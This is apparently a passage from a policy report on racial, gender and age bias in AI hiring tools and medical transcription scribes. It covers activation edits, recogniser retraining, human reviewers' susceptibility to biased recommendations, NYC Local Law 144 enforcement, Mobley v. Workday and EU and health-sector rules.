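Research from 2026 supports Karvonen and Marks's warning about bias more strongly than it supports their remedy. Arcuschin and colleagues found biases in the same direction on the same résumés, with smaller effects. They attribute the smaller effects to having asked every model to reason first. Hoffstedde and colleagues' instruction failed, which also fits the warning. But neither group repeated Karvonen and Marks's internal edit, and studies of similar edits on other tasks give reasons for caution.

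Information about gender may survive an attempt to remove it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports an experiment that pushed Llama 2's activations towards the opposite gender, then trained new classifiers to recover the original one. Their accuracy rose from 78.1% before the change to 99.3% after a standard version of it. The paper's own method lowered this to 63.3%, but it also reduced accuracy at identifying the person's profession by 6.7 points. Moving everyone to a midpoint is a different operation and may leave less information about gender, but a later layer or further training could use whatever remains.

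An edit can also change a model's activations as intended without making its outputs fairer. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) tested language models that recommend products or content. Removing a gender direction made the models' activations less sensitive to gender, but the recommendations for men and women did not become correspondingly more alike, and in some cases they diverged further. An employer that edits a model therefore has to repeat the paired tests on the model's decisions.

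The strength of the edit also matters. *DSO* (2025) reports that the strongest setting of another method reduced a measure of stereotyping almost to zero in a model that interprets images, but made the model 16 points less accurate at recognising occupations. A milder setting preserved accuracy but removed less of the bias.

### Retraining recognisers and correcting transcripts

The likely cause of many gaps is better understood in speech recognition. Recognisers tend to make the most errors on voices that are rare in their training data. The natural remedy is to add transcribed recordings of those voices to the training data, or to fine-tune the recogniser by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of recordings. In Ezema and colleagues' study of tutors, further training on recordings of Black speakers narrowed the gap but did not close it.

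Developers can also change how much each group counts in training. In the earlier example, a minority accent made up only 5% of the speech, so halving its error rate of 30% lowered the overall rate by just 0.75 points. If training gives both accents equal weight, the same improvement lowers the average by 7.5 points, while cutting the mainstream rate from 6% to 5% lowers it by 0.5. Training then strongly favors improvement on the minority accent. The model may get slightly worse at the mainstream accent, so the developer has to test both, using speakers who were not in the training data.

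A clinic that can't retrain its speech recogniser might use a language model to correct the transcripts. The model usually has only the text, not the audio. It can change "tess results" to "test results" because only one reading makes sense. But if the patient said "I can't feel my toes" and the transcript reads "I can feel my toes", nothing in the text shows the error. This may be why such corrections have not consistently closed the gaps between accents.

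Correction also replaces visible errors with plausible ones. Suppose a recogniser garbles 2% of drug names for one accent and 10% for another, and the corrector always guesses the most likely drug, which is right 80% of the time. The error rates fall to 0.4% and 2%, and the gap shrinks from 8 points to 1.6. But the second group still has five times as many errors, and each one now names a real drug that the patient never mentioned. A doctor who would have queried a garbled word may well accept a wrong drug name. The corrector would be safer if it marked doubtful words and kept the original text beside its suggestions.

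### People who review biased recommendations

Many employers rely on a recruiter to catch a tool's mistakes. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this safeguard with 528 people in the US. Each participant saw five résumés for a job and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, and of these, two were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified, to check that participants were paying attention. Because participants had to choose three of the four qualified candidates, they always favoured one group by two to one.

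Participants first chose without advice. They then saw three sets of recommendations, supposedly from an AI tool, with no racial bias, moderate bias or severe bias. The researchers based the moderate level on the behaviour of real embedding models. For well-paid jobs, the results were:

| Bias in the recommendations | Share favouring White candidates | Participants who chose mostly White candidates |
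|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | – | 49% |
| None | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate, towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe, towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate, towards other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe, towards other candidates | 0% | 9% |

The participants reproduced moderate bias almost exactly and resisted severe bias only slightly. Results for low-paid jobs were similar. People who called the recommendations poor still moved towards them in some conditions.

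A single set of recommendations gave participants little reason to suspect bias. Even in the severe condition, the tool recommended two White candidates out of four good ones. A fair tool that picked two of the four at random would do the same one time in six. Each participant saw a severely biased set only once, so they could hardly notice the pattern the researchers saw.

The experiment probably overstates how far recruiters follow advice when candidates differ in quality. Its four candidates were equally good, so participants could follow the tool without choosing a worse one. The participants came from an online panel and most had little or no hiring experience, although experience did not noticeably change the results. A professional who knows the job might overrule a tool that recommends a weaker candidate, but that would not help when candidates are closely matched, which is when small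 biases matter most.

Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Those who took it before choosing were about 13 points more likely to pick Black or Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was, so the idea is promising but needs a larger test.

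Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that requiring a human in the loop does not address this influence. Also, if recruiters read only the applications that a tool recommends, they can't reconsider anyone it wrongly rejected. Recruiters sometimes read beyond those recommendations when there are fewer applications. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which employers shortlisted 18% to 31% of applicants whom an algorithm had ranked in the bottom half.

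Recruiters might do better if they judged each application before seeing the tool's recommendation, and if they also reviewed some applications the tool had rejected. An employer could then compare their judgements with the tool's across many applicants. This would take more time and would introduce any biases the recruiters have. Doctors who sign AI-drafted notes have an advantage over recruiters because they were at the visit, but they too work from the tool's version.

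### Rejections and records already issued

*Can AI be Accountable?* describes how pymetrics had a chance to update its software during an outside audit, before the auditors applied any sanction. Such an update helps later applicants but doesn't change the outcome for anyone the old version rejected.

An employer that has kept its applications can run them through the corrected tool and contact the applicants who now pass. For the 82 pymetrics positions with adverse impact against Black applicants, the shortfall was 11,513 recommendations. That number comes from comparing selection rates, so it doesn't show which applicants should have been recommended. Rescoring would identify them, but many of the jobs would be filled by then. The employer could still invite them to apply for the next vacancy, or waive the screening stage for them.

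Rejected applicants can seldom start this process themselves, because they don't know about the gap. In the US, they also generally have only 180 days to file a discrimination charge with the EEOC, or 300 days where a state or local agency enforces a similar law. A yearly audit could therefore find a problem after the deadline has passed for people the tool rejected at the start of the year.

If a vendor trains the replacement model on an employer's current staff, and the biased tool screened many of them when they applied, the new model will learn from the old one's choices. The vendor would need to include employees hired by other routes in the training data or test specifically for the old gap.

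For clinical notes, the obstacle is usually missing evidence. Suppose a clinic learns that its scribe omitted something serious from 15% of one group's notes and 10% of another's. About 1,500 of every 10,000 notes for the first group have a serious omission, but a random audit identifies only those in its sample. If the clinic has deleted the recordings, it can't find the rest by listening again. Doctors may also have copied some of the notes into referrals and later records, so correcting the originals wouldn't correct every copy.

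The clinic can add a dated correction to each note it knows is wrong and tell anyone who received a copy. For the other notes, it could warn doctors that the scribe may have left things out and ask the affected patients to check them. The man whose chest tightens on the stairs might then notice that his note doesn't mention it. Patients who read little English, or who have forgotten what they said, would be less able to help, and their notes may be among those missing the most.

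## Legal audit duties and access to the data

Few laws require anyone to look for bias in these tools, and nobody can correct past decisions without first finding it. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of some hiring tools, but employers can often decide that the law doesn't cover them. Most other laws ban discrimination and leave the testing to the employer or vendor. No US or UK rule specifically requires anyone to measure an AI scribe's errors by patient group.

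| Rules | Who must test for bias | On what data | How often | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, hiring | Independent auditor | Past applications, or test cases if there are too few | Yearly | Public, as a summary |
| California, hiring | Nobody, but testing can help in court | Employer's choice | Employer's choice | Nobody, unless there is a dispute |
| EU, hiring (from December 2027) | Vendor | Training and test data | Before sale, then monitoring | Regulators, on request |
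| US and UK, AI scribes | Nobody specifically | – | – | – |

### New York City's yearly audit

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, bans employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish the results, along with the number of applicants in each group and the number whose group is unknown. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, although researchers have found chat models that penalise older and disabled candidates.

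If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this can't reliably detect bias because it ignores how the scores are distributed above and below the median. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants. Half of each group score 40, and the other half score 90 in group A and 60 in group B. Half of each group is above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. But an employer that interviews only applicants who score above 80 will interview 50 people from group A and none from group B.

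The data normally come from the tool's past use, and one audit can combine the records of several employers, even if they are hiring for different types of jobs. An employer may rely on a combined audit if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time. An employer that contributes 300 applications to a pool of a million can therefore publish the pool's impact ratio, which would barely change even if the tool had rejected every Black applicant among the 300.

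If there are too few past applications, the auditor may use test data, for which DCWP has set no standards. The rules also don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out. A bad audit result doesn't oblige the employer to stop using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

### Employers that decide the law doesn't apply

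Local Law 144 covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. An employer that gives the score and the recruiter's opinion equal weight could conclude that it needs no audit. Yet in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, people who could ignore a tool's moderately biased recommendations reproduced the bias almost exactly.

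Gaebler and colleagues say that employers have "unfettered discretion" to decide whether the law covers them, and cite a count of only 19 published audits in the law's first six months. Outsiders can't tell how many of the other employers broke the law, because employers that don't use a tool the law covers publish nothing, and neither do those that wrongly exempt themselves.

The law also excludes tools that search for people who haven't applied for the job. This probably exempts software that picks past applicants to suggest for a new vacancy, even though those it passes over lose a chance at the job.

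The New York State Comptroller examined DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and in December 2025 called its enforcement ineffective. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. All 32 had published audits, so reviewing them couldn't reveal employers that had wrongly exempted themselves.

The Comptroller's staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. DCWP agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full, including better handling of complaints. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to study why it receives so few complaints. It cited limited resources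 and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

Relying on complaints is a poor way to enforce this law. DCWP asks people who complain to name the tool, but an applicant who received no notice may not know the employer used one. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but they do little to deter an employer that doesn't expect anyone to check.

### California, Connecticut and Colorado

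California doesn't require employers to audit their hiring tools. Regulations in force since October 2025 apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated hiring tools and require employers to keep the tools' data for four years. If an applicant sues, the court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how well and how recently it did so, and how it responded to the results. This gives employers a reason to test, but they choose the method.

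*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut's SB 5, which took effect on October 1, 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. An applicant still needs evidence of discrimination, which a single rejection doesn't provide.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have gone further by requiring employers to assess high-risk tools for discrimination every year. Legislators postponed the Act, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that focuses on notices and explanations and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

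### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws against disparate impact. The EEOC then moved to close pending charges that relied only on disparate impact.

The order's main argument is that employers who can be liable for unequal outcomes will take race into account to avoid lawsuits, and so treat individuals unequally. This argument has some merit, because even a tool that makes no errors can have a low impact ratio if the groups' qualifications differ, and an employer that worried only about the ratio might switch to a less accurate tool.

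But a low ratio doesn't decide a case, since the employer can still argue business necessity. Without disparate impact, a plaintiff has to prove intent, which is very hard when a model has learned to use a proxy that nobody chose. The argument against the order therefore seems stronger for hiring software.

The order can't repeal disparate impact liability, because Congress wrote it into the main federal employment discrimination law in 1991. Applicants can still sue, but with little help from the one agency that can demand an employer's records before anyone files a lawsuit.

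### Mobley v. Workday

The most prominent private lawsuit is against Workday, which sells human resources software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time, sometimes within an hour or outside business hours. In July 2024, the court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims proceed (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

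The court also accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, describes how the court contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet program. An employer could use a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40 without the program taking part in the decision, but Workday's tools allegedly do take part by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

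On May 16, 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California preliminarily certified a nationwide collective for the age claim, open to people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 24, 2020. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) explains that the standard at this stage is close to plausibility, and that the only consequence is that other applicants receive notice and can join. The court did not find that Workday had discriminated. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

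On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the collective and to reject proposed nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday argues that it only supplies software and that its customers made all the disputed hiring decisions. It says that two companies built the three disputed features, trained them on different data, and left each customer to enable and configure them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the collective. The court will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

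Workday makes a weak argument when it points out that applicants report the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Most job applications end that way with or without AI, and people who got the job had little reason to join the lawsuit, so even a gap of ten percentage points in selection rates could easily not show up in these reports. A useful comparison would need selection rates by age at both sets of employers.

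Workday's better argument is that its tools may affect different jobs differently. In the pymetrics data, only some positions showed adverse impact. Measuring each job separately helps find such gaps, but it also helps a vendor argue that applicants for different jobs don't belong in one lawsuit. In 2025 the court treated the tools' effect on people over 40 as a common question, regardless of how much weight each employer gave the tools' output. It will apply a stricter standard in March.

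### Evidence that arrives years later

The applicants' own lawyers caused some of the delay in the Workday case. In its *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), the court noted that the lawyers had received a list of Workday's customers in October 2025 and had not subpoenaed anyone by mid-January.

Two rulings limited what the plaintiffs could get from Workday. In May 2026, a magistrate judge held that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The judge also held that Workday doesn't control its customers' applicant data. In July, the court added that Workday doesn't possess the data, because it is stored in separate customer accounts that Workday may not freely access.

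The applicants can still subpoena the employers, but Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that some employers responded by referring them to Workday. Workday can therefore argue that there is no evidence its tools scored most of the applicants, while much of the evidence that could settle this is in its customers' accounts.

Maatman and colleagues, whose law firm advises companies, recommend that companies have lawyers direct their bias tests so that the results stay privileged. A company that does this could find a gap between groups without rejected applicants ever learning of it. But a company might not test at all if it had to hand every bad result to the people suing it. A law could require a basic audit with published results and still let companies keep the results of any further testing privileged.

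The earliest applications in the collective will be nearly six and a half years old by the hearing in March 2027. Federal rules generally require private employers to keep hiring records for only one year unless someone files a charge, so some of the older data may no longer exist.

### The EU's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act classifies hiring tools as high-risk and puts the main duties on the vendor. Before selling a tool, the vendor must check the training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and document the tool's accuracy. It must then monitor the tool in use. Employers must assign trained people to oversee the tool and keep its logs for at least six months. Regulators can demand the documentation and the data.

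The EU AI Act doesn't prescribe an impact ratio or require vendors to publish results by group, and vendors of hiring tools generally assess their own compliance. Many audits in New York lack race data for some applicants. The Act could make such gaps easier to fill, because it allows vendors, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect bias.

None of these duties applies yet. Bommasani and colleagues give August 2, 2026 as the starting date, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the start to December 2, 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

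### Rules for AI scribes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally doesn't review AI scribes, because a 2016 law excludes software for administrative support from the definition of a medical device. A scribe that also suggested diagnoses might lose this exemption.

By contrast, NHS England said in April 2025 guidance that a scribe that uses generative AI to summarise visits is likely to count as a medical device, and asked for registration in at least Class I, the lowest risk class. For most Class I devices, the manufacturer declares its own compliance, so no outside body has to check the scribe's accuracy before a clinic uses it.

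Neither approach requires error rates by patient group, and general discrimination law does little to make up for this. A 2024 US rule requires healthcare providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use race, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Even if an AI scribe counts as decision support, it can mishear an accent or leave out what a patient said without using any of these inputs. In Britain, NHS bodies must consider how their choices affect protected groups, but the law doesn't specify which measurements they need.

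A hospital could require a vendor to provide error rates by patient group as a condition of purchase. It would also need the right to check those rates on its own recordings, since a vendor's test speakers may be easier to transcribe than the hospital's patients.

### Researchers' access to vendor data

Bommasani and colleagues could study real hiring decisions only because pymetrics agreed to share its records. The contract barred the company from editing or vetoing their findings but required the researchers to keep some company information confidential. Their access ended on December 31, 2025, so testing a new explanation for the gaps in the 82 positions requires the company's permission again. Other vendors who have seen the results have little reason to share their own records voluntarily.

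Bommasani and colleagues suggest the EU's Digital Services Act as a model. The Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million EU users to give researchers access to data. Few hiring vendors would reach that number, so a similar law for them would need another threshold, such as the number of applications they screen. Vendors could reasonably object that the data contain trade secrets and applicants' personal details. Judging by the pymetrics agreement, confidentiality terms can protect trade secrets, and researchers could analyse the records without names, as Bommasani and colleagues did.

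Vendors might respond to an access law by collecting less information about race, sex and age, which would leave researchers unable to detect a disparity from the records. Workday says that the data the applicants obtained contain no ages, and that their expert therefore did not analyse age. An access law would do little good unless it also required employers to ask applicants for this information and store it where recruiters and the hiring tool can't use it.
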